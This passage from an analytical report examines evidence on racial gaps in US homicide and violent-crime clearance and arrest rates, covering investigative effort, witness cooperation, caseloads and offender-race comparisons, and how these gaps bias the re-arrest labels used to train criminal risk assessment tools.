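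Other control variables cause a different problem, because police may learn their values only by solving the case. Police often do not know how many people took part in a killing, or how the killer knew the victim, until they have identified a suspect. Suppose that police solve 60 of 100 killings of Black victims and 75 of 100 killings of other victims, and that they record the relationship between killer and victim in every solved case and write "unknown" in every unsolved one. Whatever the victim's race, police have then solved every case with a known relationship and none of the rest, so an analysis that adjusts for the relationship would show no gap between the groups, even though the real gap is 15 percentage points.

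A similar effect probably contributes to the gap's fall to about 2 points when Campedelli adds the victim-offender relationship. Among matched victims, the gap fell by 57% in MAP but only 32% in NIBRS. A larger fall is expected in MAP because its definition of a solved case already depends on police knowing something about the offender. The relationship also helps predict whether a case will be solved, because killings by relatives and friends are easier to solve than killings by strangers. Two points is therefore more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of the gap between otherwise similar cases.

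The circumstances raise the same concern, and Campedelli acknowledges that police sometimes record them from incomplete information. He replies that each type of circumstance is about equally common among Black and non-Black victims. If so, adjusting for circumstances cannot remove much of the gap, because a control matters mainly when the groups differ on it. His reply does not cover the number of offenders, which he used in the matching.

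There may also be errors in the other direction, because neither file records whether anyone saw the killing, what forensic evidence police found or whether the victim had a criminal record. Campedelli calculated how strong a missing factor would have to be to eliminate the gap and judged the required strength unreasonably large. That makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to a single omission, but it does not show whether the gap comes from police effort or a lack of witnesses. The section "Whether investigative effort explains the gap" covers direct evidence on detectives' work.

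### Neighbourhood as a confounder or a pathway

The location of a killing may account for much of the remaining difference. The study's listed variables identify police agencies by type, so a killing in Chicago could be matched with one in a smaller Illinois city. If Black victims are concentrated in cities whose police solve few murders regardless of the victim's race, the difference between cities will look like an effect of race.

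Fagan and Geller analysed 584,189 homicides reported to the FBI between 1976 and 2009, using regressions that allowed for differences between counties. Police were significantly more likely to make an arrest when the victim was White. The social and demographic make-up of the county explained a substantial part of this difference but not all of it. Counties with large minority populations had lower clearance rates.

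To test smaller areas, Campedelli linked MAP to *Washington Post* data that include the coordinates of each killing. He then added the share of households that were Black and the share earning more than $100,000 a year in the surrounding census block group, a unit of a few streets. In cases where the two sources agreed on the outcome, the matched estimate fell from 4.4 points to 3.2. When he also included the cases where they disagreed, using the newspaper's version, it fell from 3.3 points to 1.9. Across his four comparisons, the reduction ranges from about a quarter to almost half, though he describes it as slight.

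Whether to adjust for neighbourhood depends on the question. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Campedelli argues that neighbourhood is not one, because where someone dies cannot determine their race. In his view, race affects where people live, which in turn affects whether police catch their killers, so adjusting for neighbourhood hides part of the harm. But someone asking whether detectives treat two deaths on the same street differently has to adjust for it, and the best estimate of that difference is about 2 to 3 points.

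Earlier research on neighbourhoods is as divided as research on race. Campedelli cites Nick Petersen's 2017 study as evidence that police solve more homicides in disadvantaged areas, while Fagan and Geller cite it as evidence that police solve fewer in mostly Black and Latino areas. Both findings could be true, since poverty and ethnic make-up are separate measures.

### Arrests in large cities

The national files do not separate arrests from exceptional clearances, but The Washington Post did. Its reporters collected police records on more than 52,000 homicides in 50 large cities, mostly for the decade ending in 2017, and checked the totals against FBI data. By its 2019 count, police made an arrest in 63% of killings of White victims, 48% of killings of Latino victims and 46% of killings of Black victims.

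This 17-point gap between White and Black victims is larger than either national gap, perhaps partly because the newspaper did not count Latino victims as White. None of the figures adjusts for the type of killing, and Prison Policy Initiative's *Research roundup* (2021) repeats the reporters' caution that distrust of police may explain some of the difference. It adds that a disproportionate share of murders of Black people involve guns, which make cases harder to solve.

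The racial gap in arrest rates varies widely between cities. McLaughlin (2018), in *Mapping Homicides and Arrest Rates in the United States*, reports from an early version of the data that police in 44 of 47 cities made arrests more often when the victim was White. In Oakland, an arrest was nearly twice as likely for a White victim as for a Black one. According to ABA Journal, Boston had the widest gap, with arrests in nearly 90% of killings of White victims and 42% of killings of Black victims. In five cities, including Birmingham, Alabama, and Durham, North Carolina, police made arrests at least as often when the victim was Black. More recently, The Marshall Project found that between 2014 and 2023, St. Louis police solved fewer than half of the killings of Black victims and two-thirds of the killings of White victims.

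The newspaper also mapped arrests within each city. In areas where police made an arrest in fewer than a third of homicides, the average arrest rate was 14%, compared with 89% in areas where they made an arrest in at least two-thirds. Much of that gap exists because the areas were defined by their arrest rates, but it still shows how much arrest rates can differ between areas served by the same police force.

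### Women, older people, and Hispanic and Indigenous victims

Black's theory fits the records better for race than for sex. It predicts less police effort for female victims, but *Homicide Clearance Rates in the United States, 1976–2017* (Avdija, Gallagher and Woods, 2022) found a clearance rate 8.4% higher for women than for men. Cases were most likely to stay unsolved when the victim was a Black man aged 21 to 30 killed in a juvenile gang dispute. *Homicides in England and Wales* (2025) also found higher odds of clearance for female victims and for people who lived with the suspect, and lower odds for gang killings. A simple explanation is that women's cases are easier to solve, because women are more often killed by a partner, whom police can quickly identify.

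The evidence on age is less clear. Most studies find that police solve a higher share of killings of children, who are usually killed by someone they know. Black's theory predicts the opposite because it ranks the young below the old. In England and Wales, the odds of clearance were lower for victims over 46, which also contradicts the theory.

Killings of transgender people provide a more direct test of whether respect for the victim matters. *Deadnamed and Denied Justice* analysed such killings between 2010 and 2021 and found that police were substantially less likely to make an arrest when they had deadnamed the victim (used a name the person had given up). Police more often deadnamed victims who were Black or had a history of sex work. Deadnaming may reflect low regard for the victim, as Black's theory would suggest, but it could also itself make an arrest less likely if friends and witnesses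 do not recognise the name in a police appeal.

Classification is the main obstacle to measuring clearance rates for Hispanic victims. Roberts and Lyons (2011), in *Hispanic Victims and Homicide Clearance by Arrest*, pointed out that most earlier studies had divided victims into two groups, such as White and African American, and they analysed Hispanic victims separately. CBS News did the same with FBI data and found that murders of White victims were about 30% more likely to be solved than murders of Hispanic victims, and 50% more likely than murders of Black victims, according to The Washington Times (2023). If many of the victims Campedelli counted as non-Black were Hispanic, they lowered that group's clearance rate, and his raw gap understates the difference between Black and non-Hispanic White victims.

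The national comparison shows almost nothing about Indigenous victims. MAP has 4,204 American Indian and Alaska Native victims, 0.8% of the total, and Campedelli placed them in the non-Black group. Yet *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* gives a 2023 homicide rate of 19.7 per 100,000 for American Indian and Alaska Native men and 3.5 for White men. The rates for women were 5.0 for American Indian and Alaska Native women and 1.7 for White women. Native News Online's *New FBI Report Details Patterns of Violence Against Native Women* cites a Bureau of Indian Affairs estimate of 4,200 unsolved cases of missing and murdered Indigenous people, which advocates consider too low. A clearance rate cannot be calculated from that estimate because it combines disappearances with killings and excludes solved cases. *Examining the Dynamics of Asian American and American Indian Homicide* (2025) describes scholarly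 attention to these victims as minimal.

### Which gap reaches a training label

The raw gap matters more for a risk tool than the adjusted gap, because a re-arrest label is 0 whatever the reason for the missing arrest. In the invented city of the previous section, the difference between the groups' labelling probabilities was 60% of the clearance gap. At that ratio, MAP's raw gap of 13.2 points would produce a difference of 7.9 points, while the adjusted gap of 4.4 points would produce a difference of only 2.6. A developer who corrected the labels using the adjusted gap would leave two-thirds of the error uncorrected.

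Exceptional clearances make the raw gap harder to use. Fogliato and colleagues found that police exceptionally cleared 5% of murders by Black offenders and 14% of murders by White offenders, with similar results when they grouped cases by the victim's race. Their percentages come from a different selection of cases, but applying them to Campedelli's NIBRS figures gives a rough estimate. Counting only arrests, police would have cleared about 47% of killings of Black victims and 50% of the others, a gap of only about 2 points. However, some of the offenders in the exceptionally cleared cases had died, so they have no future outcomes that could be mislabeled. If all of them had died, those cases should be left out, and the gap among living offenders would be about 8 points.

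Homicides are also a small part of violent crime, so most violent re-arrest labels depend on assaults and robberies, which "Arrest rates by the race of victim and offender" covers. Only the gap within a county affects a tool trained on that county's records. In Boston that gap could be several times the national one. In Birmingham, where police made arrests at least as often for Black victims, a correction based on the national gap would add a bias that the local homicide labels did not have.

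## Whether investigative effort explains the gap

The national files record which killings police solved, but not what detectives did in each case. The gap Campedelli found could mean that detectives work less on Black victims' cases, or that they do the same work but solve fewer of them. To tell which, researchers have to measure how much work detectives do on each case, or change that amount and see how clearance responds.

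### Four explanations and their predictions

The gap in clearance rates may exist because police neglect some victims, have too many cases, meet witnesses who will not talk, or face cases that are harder to solve. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in investigation records.

| Explanation | Prediction | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of some victims | Fewer detectives, interviews and tests for those victims, even when the cases start with the same evidence and the unit is equally busy | Case files and work logs, by the victim's race |
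| Caseload and resources | Less work on every case when detectives have too many, whatever the victim's race | Cases per detective, before and after staffing or crime changes |
| Distrust or fear | Just as many attempts to reach witnesses, but fewer witnesses who agree to talk | Attempted and completed interviews |
| Harder cases | Equal work, but less evidence at the start, and no gap between cases with the same early evidence | Evidence recorded in the first hours, before anyone knows the outcome |

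These causes can also produce one another. A detective who visits once gives a frightened witness fewer chances to talk than one who visits five times, so a file without witness statements may reflect distrust, neglect or both. Fogliato and colleagues also treat neglect and distrust as compatible, but they expect neglect to matter more for assaults and robberies than for murder and rape, because police short of resources may prioritize the most serious crimes.

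### Extra detectives in Boston

Unequal effort can cause a clearance gap only if effort affects clearance, and for decades many researchers thought it hardly did. In 1975 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a study based on observations of detectives in 25 police agencies and a survey of 156 more. Its results suggested that clearance depends on circumstances, such as whether someone saw the offender. Braga and Dusseault (2017), in *Can Police Improve Homicide Clearance Rates?*, contrast this view with later work by John Eck, who sorted cases into three groups: those that no reasonable amount of work will solve, those where the suspect is clear from the start, and those that police will solve only if they put in the work. Unequal effort therefore matters mainly for the third group, which some police tools are designed to identify.

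Researchers were able to test this in Boston, where police cleared about 44% of homicides between 2004 and 2011, compared with 63% nationally. From January 2012 the department added a detective to each homicide squad, hired a crime analyst and added an officer to support witnesses and victims' families. It also trained staff, standardised its procedures and held monthly reviews in which other detectives criticised open investigations.

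| Boston homicides | 2007–2011 | 2012–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide detectives per case | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Witnesses interviewed after the initial scene | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Items of evidence analysed by the crime lab | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Cases with DNA testing | 28.6% | 43.0% |
| Cases with a search warrant | 59.9% | 70.9% |
| Cases cleared | 47.1% (148 of 314) | 56.9% (86 of 151) |

The rise of 9.8 percentage points is statistically significant, though only narrowly. It may understate the improvement, because Braga and Dusseault counted clearances up to March 2016 and detectives had years longer to solve the earlier killings. Clearance in the rest of Massachusetts fell from 60.0% to 45.1% over the same periods. Boston therefore gained almost 25 points relative to the rest of the state, but more than half of that figure comes from the unexplained decline there. The national rate was stable, which suggests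 a gain nearer 10 points.

Boston also had fewer homicides after the reforms, about 50 a year compared with 63 before, so each detective's caseload fell for two reasons. In a regression that controlled for workload, neighbourhood, weapon and circumstances, the odds of clearance were still 43.4% higher after the reforms. Braga and Dusseault could not tell which of the changes mattered most.

The Boston results show that effort matters, but not that it explains the city's racial gap in clearance. In the same regression, the odds of clearance for a Black victim were 0.142 times those for a White victim. If police cleared 90% of killings of White victims, they would clear about 56% of otherwise similar killings of Black victims. The data include only 40 White victims, and the margin of error for this estimate runs from roughly 25% to 83%. The case files list the detectives, interviews and tests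 for every killing, so they could show whether Black victims' cases got less work, but the published evaluation compares these counts only between the two periods, not by victims' race.

It is also unclear whether the reforms narrowed the gap. Braga and Dusseault predict that the chance of clearance for a 24-year-old Black man shot outdoors in a gang dispute rose from 27.6% to 43.1%. The 43.4% increase in the odds of clearance would by itself raise that chance only to about 35%. In any case, the regression assumes that the reforms multiplied the odds by the same amount for every victim.

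Other research also links investigative effort to clearance. *The Impact of Investigation Strategies and Tactics on Homicide Clearance* (Pizarro et al., 2020) found that investigators' tactics affected the odds of clearance after controlling for other factors. The National Case Closed Project (2023) reviewed the research and found that more effort is generally associated with higher clearance for homicides and shootings. These correlations are hard to interpret without a change like Boston's, because detectives have more to do when they have a good lead and less when the suspect is obvious.

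### Fatal and non-fatal shootings

Whether a gunshot victim lives or dies can depend on where the bullet lands, but police investigate the two outcomes very differently. *Why do gun murders have a higher clearance rate than gunshot assaults?* (Cook, Braga and colleagues, 2019) used this difference as a natural experiment, comparing all 204 fatal shooting cases in Boston from 2010 to 2014 with a random sample of 231 non-fatal cases. The two sets were nearly indistinguishable in circumstances and victims, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Cook is an emeritus professor. The table's counts of investigative work are medians from *Policing Gun Violence*, Cook's slides on the study.

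| Boston shootings | Fatal | Non-fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews at the scene | 7 | 4 |
| Later interviews | 2 | 0 |
| Later search warrants | 1 | 0 |
| Ballistic tests | 9 | 5 |
| Arrest within two days | 11% | 11% |
| Arrest after that | 32% | 8% |
| Arrest in total | 43% | 19% |

The identical arrest rates in the first two days suggest that both sets contained the same share of easy cases. The gap opened later, when homicide detectives kept working and the investigators of non-fatal shootings mostly did not.

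Witnesses may also be more willing to name a killer than someone who only wounded his victim. Police solved 27% of all fatal cases with the help of a witness from the scene, compared with 12% of non-fatal cases, and this difference makes up more than half of the total gap. Cook responds that extra effort persuades witnesses to cooperate. The study cannot fully separate these explanations, since the victim's death could increase both the detectives' effort and the witnesses' willingness. Having a living victim helped surprisingly little, as survivors identified the shooter in only 12% of the non-fatal cases that police solved, or about 2% of all non-fatal cases.

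The result means that two men who fire at someone with the same intent can have very different chances of a positive label in a risk tool's training data. Cook and colleagues sampled about a quarter of the non-fatal cases, so non-fatal cases outnumbered fatal ones by more than four to one. Most shootings in the arrest data are therefore non-fatal, the kind that police investigate less.

Low effort can widen a racial gap even if detectives treat every victim alike. In Cook's slides, which use slightly different totals from the published study, police solved 40% of fatal gang or drug shootings and 12% of non-fatal ones. For personal disputes, they solved 67% and 56%, although these figures come from fewer than 50 cases. Suppose that gang or drug disputes account for 80% of the shootings in one group and 40% in another, and personal disputes account for the rest. With the effort they give to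 homicides, police would solve 45% of the first group's cases and 56% of the second's. With the effort they give to non-fatal shootings, they would solve 21% and 38%. The gap grows from 11 points to 18 because reducing effort lowers the clearance rate most for the harder cases.

### Effort by the victim's race

Few studies have measured effort separately for victims of different races, and their results conflict. Ohio State University's *Study Finds Homicide Detectives Work Aggressively To Solve All Cases* (2003) reports that the sociologist Richard Lundman and a co-author, studying one city, found no evidence that detectives spent less time or effort on Black victims' cases. Lundman attributed this to the visibility of murder and the pressure on detectives to solve it. But the main result was that the victim's race did not affect whether police solved the murder, and solving a murder is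 only an indirect measure of effort.

*Homicide Clearances* (2012), a dissertation, reanalysed case data that Charles Wellford and James Cronin had collected in four large cities. The apparent effects of the victim's and offender's race disappeared after adjusting for investigative effort and the severity of the case. The dissertation presents this as support for the view that police pursue all murders equally. But the effects would also disappear if police put less effort into some murders because of race, since the analysis adjusts for effort.

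Suppose detectives solve 70% of cases when they make a full effort and 40% when they do not. If they make a full effort for 80% of White victims and 50% of Black victims, they will solve 64% of cases with White victims and 55% of cases with Black victims. Neglect causes the whole 9-point gap, yet an analysis that holds effort fixed will find no gap. To test for neglect, researchers have to treat effort as the outcome and check whether it differs by race among cases that began with similar evidence.

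Pierce, Radelet and colleagues (2014), in *Race and the Construction of Evidence in Homicide Cases*, came closer to this by using the thickness of prosecutors' files on more than 400 homicides in Caddo Parish, Louisiana, as a measure of effort. Cases with White female victims had thicker files than others, even after controlling for aggravating factors, and cases with Black victims had the thinnest. File thickness reflects how hard prosecutors worked for a conviction, so it is weak evidence about unsolved cases. It is more relevant to tools like OGRS that predict reconviction.

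Hours of work would be a better measure of detectives' effort. Fallik, Victory and Dobrin (2022), in *Detective Effort Among Complainant and Suspect Racial and Ethnic Dyads*, had detectives report their hours on each case and matched them to the race of the complainant and the suspect. But detectives who neglect some victims may not report their hours accurately.

The largest study uses prosecutors' assessments of the evidence instead of self-reports. Rizzotti's *Racial Discrimination against Crime Victims* starts from data on 704,211 victims of violent crime in Chicago. Police there ask the county prosecutor's office to approve felony charges, and if it refuses, they can still record the crime as solved. Rizzotti compares cases that police marked as solved after the same length of time. Prosecutors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to accept a homicide case if the victim was Black rather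 than White, and 2.2 points less likely to accept a case of non-fatal violence. For Hispanic victims, acceptance was 3.9 points lower in homicides but about 2 points higher in non-fatal cases.

Rizzotti concludes that detectives settle for weaker evidence when the victim is Black, and attributes this to prejudice. The gap was about the same for experienced and new detectives, which makes it less likely that detectives simply misunderstand what prosecutors need. For homicides with Black victims, the gap was much smaller when the detective was also Black. Prejudice among other detectives could explain this, but so could witnesses speaking more freely to Black detectives. Rizzotti also assumes that uncooperative witnesses slow an investigation without changing the standard of evidence at which detectives stop. But if some witnesses will never testify, a detective could do everything possible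 and still send prosecutors a weak case.

The test also covers only cases that police called solved. Detectives create the clearance gap partly by giving up on cases, and prosecutors never review the cases they abandon. Rizzotti's figures are good evidence of unequal investigative work in Chicago, but they do not show how much of the city's clearance gap comes from it.

Only 70% of the homicides and 50% of the non-fatal violent crimes that Chicago police consider solved reach prosecution. When prosecutors reject a case, police release the suspect and record an exceptional clearance, even though they had arrested him. His label in the training data therefore depends on whether the developers count arrests that did not lead to charges.

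### Witnesses who do not cooperate

The evidence that distrust reduces calls to the police is stronger than the evidence that it blocks investigations. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2024), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, studied 13 large US cities after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Gunshots rose sharply while 911 calls fell. National survey data also showed victims becoming less likely to report crimes because they mistrusted the police. A witness who will not call 911 may also refuse to talk to a detective, but the researchers did not measure that.

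NIBRS contains one direct sign of whether victims cooperate, because police can clear a case exceptionally when the victim refuses to help. Fogliato and colleagues examined these clearances in data on more than three million violent incidents from 16 states. The share of incidents that police cleared for this reason did not differ by the race of the victim or the offender. If Black victims were much less willing to cooperate, one would expect a higher share among their cases.

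The finding is weaker than it looks, because an exceptional clearance requires an identified offender. If a victim refuses to name an attacker at the start, the case usually stays open as an ordinary unsolved crime. The category also excludes refusals by bystanders, whose help matters most in a homicide. In Chicago, Rizzotti found that refusals to cooperate were most common among Black victims of non-fatal violence. The two results come from different places and periods, and Chicago's police may use the category differently. To separate distrust from neglect, researchers would need to count how often detectives approached each witness and how often the witness agreed to talk.

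### Caseloads and New Orleans's 98%

*Solving Homicides* argues that heavy caseloads leave detectives too little time for cases they could otherwise solve. This could produce a racial gap between cities if Black victims more often live where detectives are busiest. In a similar test, Fogliato and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of officers per incident and the share of offenders who were Black. But they counted all officers, and a large force can still have few detectives.

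A simple caseload explanation also does not fit the national clearance rates, which stayed steady as crime fell. Leipold suggests that police forces moved resources from solving crimes to preventing them, so fewer crimes did not mean more work on each one.

In New Orleans, the homicide clearance rate rose from 43% in 2022 to 98% for the year up to 12 August 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *NOPD homicide clearance rate hits 98%, up from 43% in 2022*). The city had 266 killings in 2022, and many homicide detectives had 15 or 16 cases each. Most now have three or four, compared with a national figure of about five or six. The number of homicide victims fell from 156 in the first half of 2022 to 44 in the first half of 2026 (New Orleans Police Department, 2026, *New Orleans Reports 70% Drop in Violent Crime Since 2022*). The department attributes the higher clearance rate to community trust and daily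 help from state and federal agencies, as well as to the fall in crime. Because all of these changed together, it is unclear how much of the rise was due to lighter caseloads alone.

The rate also rose quickly in 2017, from 27% to 57% in five months, according to the New Orleans Police Department. A rate for part of a year is unstable because detectives have had little time to solve the latest killings. The department's 2017 count of cleared cases also included those in which it had obtained a warrant but not necessarily made an arrest.

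Part of the 98% clearance rate comes from old cases, because the rate divides all murders cleared this year, including those from earlier years, by the murders committed this year. By mid-August there had been 49 murders in 2026, so a rate of 98% means 48 clearances. At least seven of those were for killings in earlier years, the oldest from 2021. Those seven add 14 points to the 2026 rate but would have added less than 3 points in 2022, when there were far more killings.

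Police had made arrests in about two-thirds of this year's murders, so a developer who used 98% as the chance of arrest after a murder would overstate it by almost half. The 98% rate could also hide a racial gap. There could be almost no gap if police had solved all but one of the year's murders, but about 16 had led to no arrest, and the city's rate does not show who the victims were.

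## Arrest rates by the race of victim and offender

The homicide studies group cases by victim because many killings have no known killer. But a risk tool's labels describe offenders, and most violent re-arrests are for assault or robbery. Victims of those crimes usually survive and can often describe their attacker, so researchers can compare how often police arrest White and Black offenders for the same type of crime.

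### Lone offenders in 16 states

In 2021, Fogliato and colleagues compared arrest rates by the race of victim and offender in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded in NIBRS between 2007 and 2016. Their main analysis covers incidents with one victim and one offender, each Black or White, and excludes exceptional clearances.

| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Black rate as a share of White rate |
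|---|---|---|---|
| All violent offences | 56% | 42% | 75% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 53% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 71% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 92% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 93% |

Suppose a White man and a Black man each commit one robbery after release, both victims call the police, and these rates apply. The White man has a 36% chance of being labeled as re-arrested, and the Black man has a 19% chance. A model calibrated to re-arrest would estimate the White man's risk at nearly twice the Black man's, although both committed the same crime. Models trained on such arrests may therefore understate the risk of people whose crimes go unsolved, and in these data those people are more often Black.

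Arrests were most common when the victim and offender were both White, less common when one was White and the other Black, and least common when both were Black. If only the victim's race mattered, Black and White offenders would be equally likely to be arrested for attacking a White victim. Police may respond to the race of both people, but geography could produce the same pattern. Crimes in which both people are Black happen mostly where many Black people live. If police in those places make few arrests regardless of the race of the people involved, these crimes will have the lowest arrest rate.

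The restriction to lone offenders leaves out a larger share of Black offenders than of White ones. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, counts the offenders whom victims described to the NCVS. His figures imply that about 47% of Black offenders and 23% of White offenders acted with someone else. The 16 states are also not representative of the country. As late as 2021, NIBRS covered less than 30% of the population in California, Florida and New York, which together have more than a fifth of the country's Black residents.

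### Memphis and Nashville

Fogliato and colleagues trace most of the gap to differences between police departments. They give the example of Nashville and Memphis, Tennessee, where arrest rates for simple assault differ by a factor of about two. Most residents are Black in Memphis but not in Nashville.

The table below combines the two cities' arrest rates with invented numbers of assaults. Within each city, police arrest Black and White offenders at the same rate.

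| | Memphis | Nashville | Both cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assaults by Black offenders | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Arrests for them | 200 (25%) | 200 (50%) | 400 (33%) |
| Assaults by White offenders | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Arrests for them | 50 (25%) | 300 (50%) | 350 (44%) |

The combined data show a gap of about 10 points that exists in neither city. Two-thirds of the Black offenders are in the city where police make fewer arrests, compared with a quarter of the White offenders.

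The effect on a risk tool depends on where its training data come from. A tool trained only on Memphis records would understate everyone's risk, but it would treat Black and White defendants alike. A tool trained on both cities could give Black defendants lower scores on average. State and national tools are therefore more exposed to this problem than single-county tools, although a county with several police departments can have a smaller version of it.

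Part of the difference between the two cities could also come from which incidents the police record. If one department writes a report on every minor scuffle and another only on the more serious ones, the first will have a lower arrest rate even if it arrests just as many people. An offender's chance of getting a positive label would then differ less between the two cities than the arrest rates do.

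### Why a single race effect can mislead

Researchers usually try to remove such differences with logistic regression, holding other characteristics fixed. D'Alessio and Stolzenberg (2003), in *Race and the probability of arrest*, were among the first to apply this approach to NIBRS. Theirs is one of several analyses in which police were less likely to arrest Black offenders than White ones for assault and robbery, even after controlling for the characteristics of the crime. The difference was negligible for rape.

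Like Campedelli's model, a standard regression of this kind assumes that race has the same effect in every type of incident. Fogliato and colleagues checked that assumption by reweighting their data. They picked a characteristic, such as the victim's age, gave more weight to incidents with low values, and fitted the same regression again. They then shifted the extra weight towards higher values, refitting the regression to see whether the race coefficient changed. If race has the same effect everywhere, the coefficient should barely move, because only the mix of incidents has changed.

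In their data the coefficient changed in size and sometimes in sign. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose police arrest 60% of White offenders and 50% of Black offenders in assaults by strangers, and 40% and 45% in assaults by acquaintances. If half of each group's assaults are by strangers, the overall arrest rate is 50% for White offenders and 47.5% for Black offenders. If only a quarter are by strangers, the rates are 45% and 46.25%, so Black offenders now have the higher rate. Each average is correct for its mix of assaults, but neither shows that White offenders are arrested more often in stranger assaults and Black offenders more often in acquaintance assaults.

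The check casts doubt on earlier results that give a single race effect for each offence, including those of D'Alessio and Stolzenberg. Different samples could produce different race effects even if police behaved identically in all of them. The check also means that a developer cannot use the coefficient from one set of states to correct a tool in another.

### Adding the crimes that police never hear about

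All the arrest rates above cover only crimes that police recorded. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for unreported sex offences, robberies and assaults, using NIBRS records from 2006 to 2015.

They began with 11,145 incidents from the NCVS, which represent about 40 million crimes after weighting. They used these to estimate how likely a crime is to reach the police, given its type, the injury, the weapon, the place, and the age, sex and race of the people involved. They then applied those probabilities to the incidents in NIBRS. If a certain kind of assault has a 50% chance of reaching the police, each recorded case represents two assaults. If police record 100 of these assaults and make 40 arrests, the arrest rate is 40% for recorded assaults but 20% for all assaults (40 / 200).

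About half of violent offences became known to the police, and about one in five led to an arrest. Crimes by Black offenders became known to the police slightly more often than crimes by White offenders but led to arrest less often. After the regressions controlled for the characteristics of the crimes, the arrest gap was close to zero for assaults but remained for robberies. Accounting for unreported crimes narrowed the robbery gap, but White robbers were still more likely to be arrested, including when several people had committed the robbery together.

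These results are better suited to a training label than arrest rates for recorded crimes alone, but they assume that police are as likely to learn of a given type of crime in the places NIBRS covers as in the country as a whole. They also assume that police record every crime they learn about, which they do not. If police fail to record attacks on Black victims more often than attacks on other victims, the true chance of arrest for attacks on Black victims is lower than the estimate.

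As with homicide, the raw gap carries over into a tool trained on pooled data, so the labels can be far from fair even though the adjusted gaps are small.

### Whether violent arrests measure violent offending

Many validation studies assume that arrests for violence are a nearly unbiased record of who commits it. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people. The paper calls violent arrest "the most unbiased criterion available". One reason it gives is the usual one, that police have less discretion over arrests for violence.

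The same reasoning appears in *Not as Simple as It Looked* (2024), a study of arrests for homicide, rape, robbery and felonious assault in Cincinnati. But discretion concerns what an officer does with a suspect. Even a detective who exercises no discretion in this sense, and arrests every robber he can identify, will arrest more robbers where witnesses talk to police and cameras work.

Skeem and Lowenkamp support their position by noting that victims' descriptions of their attackers show about the same racial differences as arrests do, as do people's own accounts of the serious violence they have committed. They add that when someone's changeable risk factors on the PCRA improve or worsen, the likelihood of re-arrest changes too, which suggests that arrests track real behaviour. This last argument cannot settle the question, because re-arrests would still rise and fall with risk within each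 group even if police caught offenders in one group half as often as in the other.

The strongest evidence comes from comparing arrests with victims' descriptions of offenders, and later studies have extended this comparison. Beck and Blumstein (2018) compared the Black share of offenders in the 2010 NCVS with the Black share of adult arrestees. They found that for violent crime as a whole, the arrest share was 0.97 times the share that victims reported, and concluded that arrest is a reasonable proxy for involvement in non-fatal violence. Beck repeated the comparison for 2018 and separated out the crimes that victims said police knew about.

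| Share of people, 2018 | Black, all non-fatal violence | White, all non-fatal violence | Black, serious violence | White, serious violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders described by victims | 28.9% | 52.2% | 35.9% | 43.8% |
| Offenders in crimes known to police | 34.9% | 48.3% | 42.8% | 40.9% |
| People arrested | 33.0% | 45.9% | 36.1% | 38.7% |

For serious violence (rape, robbery and aggravated assault), Beck found no statistically significant difference between the racial mix of offenders and that of arrestees. He concluded that police arrested Black and White people in proportion to their involvement in these crimes.

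The lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove that arrest rates are equal. Dividing each group's share of arrests by its share of offenders gives its relative chance of arrest. For serious crimes known to police, this ratio is 0.84 for Black offenders and 0.95 for White offenders, so Black offenders had about 11% fewer arrests per offender than White offenders. For all non-fatal violence known to police, the ratios were nearly equal.

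The direction reverses if the calculation includes crimes that police never heard about. Black offenders then had about 14% more arrests per offender than White offenders for serious violence and about 30% more for all non-fatal violence, probably because a larger share of Black offenders' crimes reached the police. Misclassification may explain some of the difference, because these figures count Hispanic people separately and victims often could not tell whether an attacker was Hispanic. If victims described some Hispanic attackers as White, the figures overstate the White share of offenders and understate the White arrest rate.

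Missing descriptions of offenders could bias the comparison the other way. Victims gave the offender's race or ethnicity in 88% of incidents with White victims but 82% of incidents with Black victims. If the offenders they could not describe were mostly of the victim's own race, the survey undercounts Black offenders, and the comparison overstates how often police arrest them.

National shares can also hide local gaps like those in Memphis and Nashville. Extra arrests of Black offenders in some places can offset missing arrests in others, so the totals can match even though few local tools have accurate labels. This may be one reason why Beck's figures for crimes known to police show equal treatment overall while the 16 states show a ratio of 75%. The restriction to lone offenders may be another.

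Skeem and Lowenkamp's data show how much the choice between these estimates matters. They followed about 33,000 federal offenders, pairing each Black person with a White person of similar age, sex and offence. Police later arrested 9% of the Black offenders and 6% of the White offenders for violence, a ratio of 1.5. Dividing this ratio by Black offenders' chance of arrest relative to White offenders' gives the ratio of true reoffending, if each reoffender commits one offence and police arrest nobody wrongly.

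| Black offenders' chance of arrest relative to White offenders' | Source of the figure | Implied ratio of Black to White violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 states, recorded crimes | 2.0 |
| 100% | Assumption that violent arrests are unbiased | 1.5 |
| 130% | National survey, including unreported crimes | 1.2 |

At the same PCRA score, White participants were 0.83 times as likely as Black participants to have a violent re-arrest, which the paper interprets as a modest overestimate of White participants' risk. If the 75% figure were right, the difference in actual violence would be larger, and the tool would favour Black participants by more than the arrest data suggest. If the 130% figure were right, the extra arrests would more than account for the difference. Neither figure comes from federal offenders, so the table does not show which direction is correct. It does show that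 violent arrest could be the least biased measure available and still be substantially biased in either direction.

Other data support the view that the bias is small. As Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues note, surveys of jail inmates in the 1970s and a long-running study of serious juvenile offenders both found no racial difference in arrests for the crimes people said they had committed. Both groups had already come into contact with the justice system, so these studies cannot measure how often offenders avoid arrest entirely.

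### Partners in the same crime

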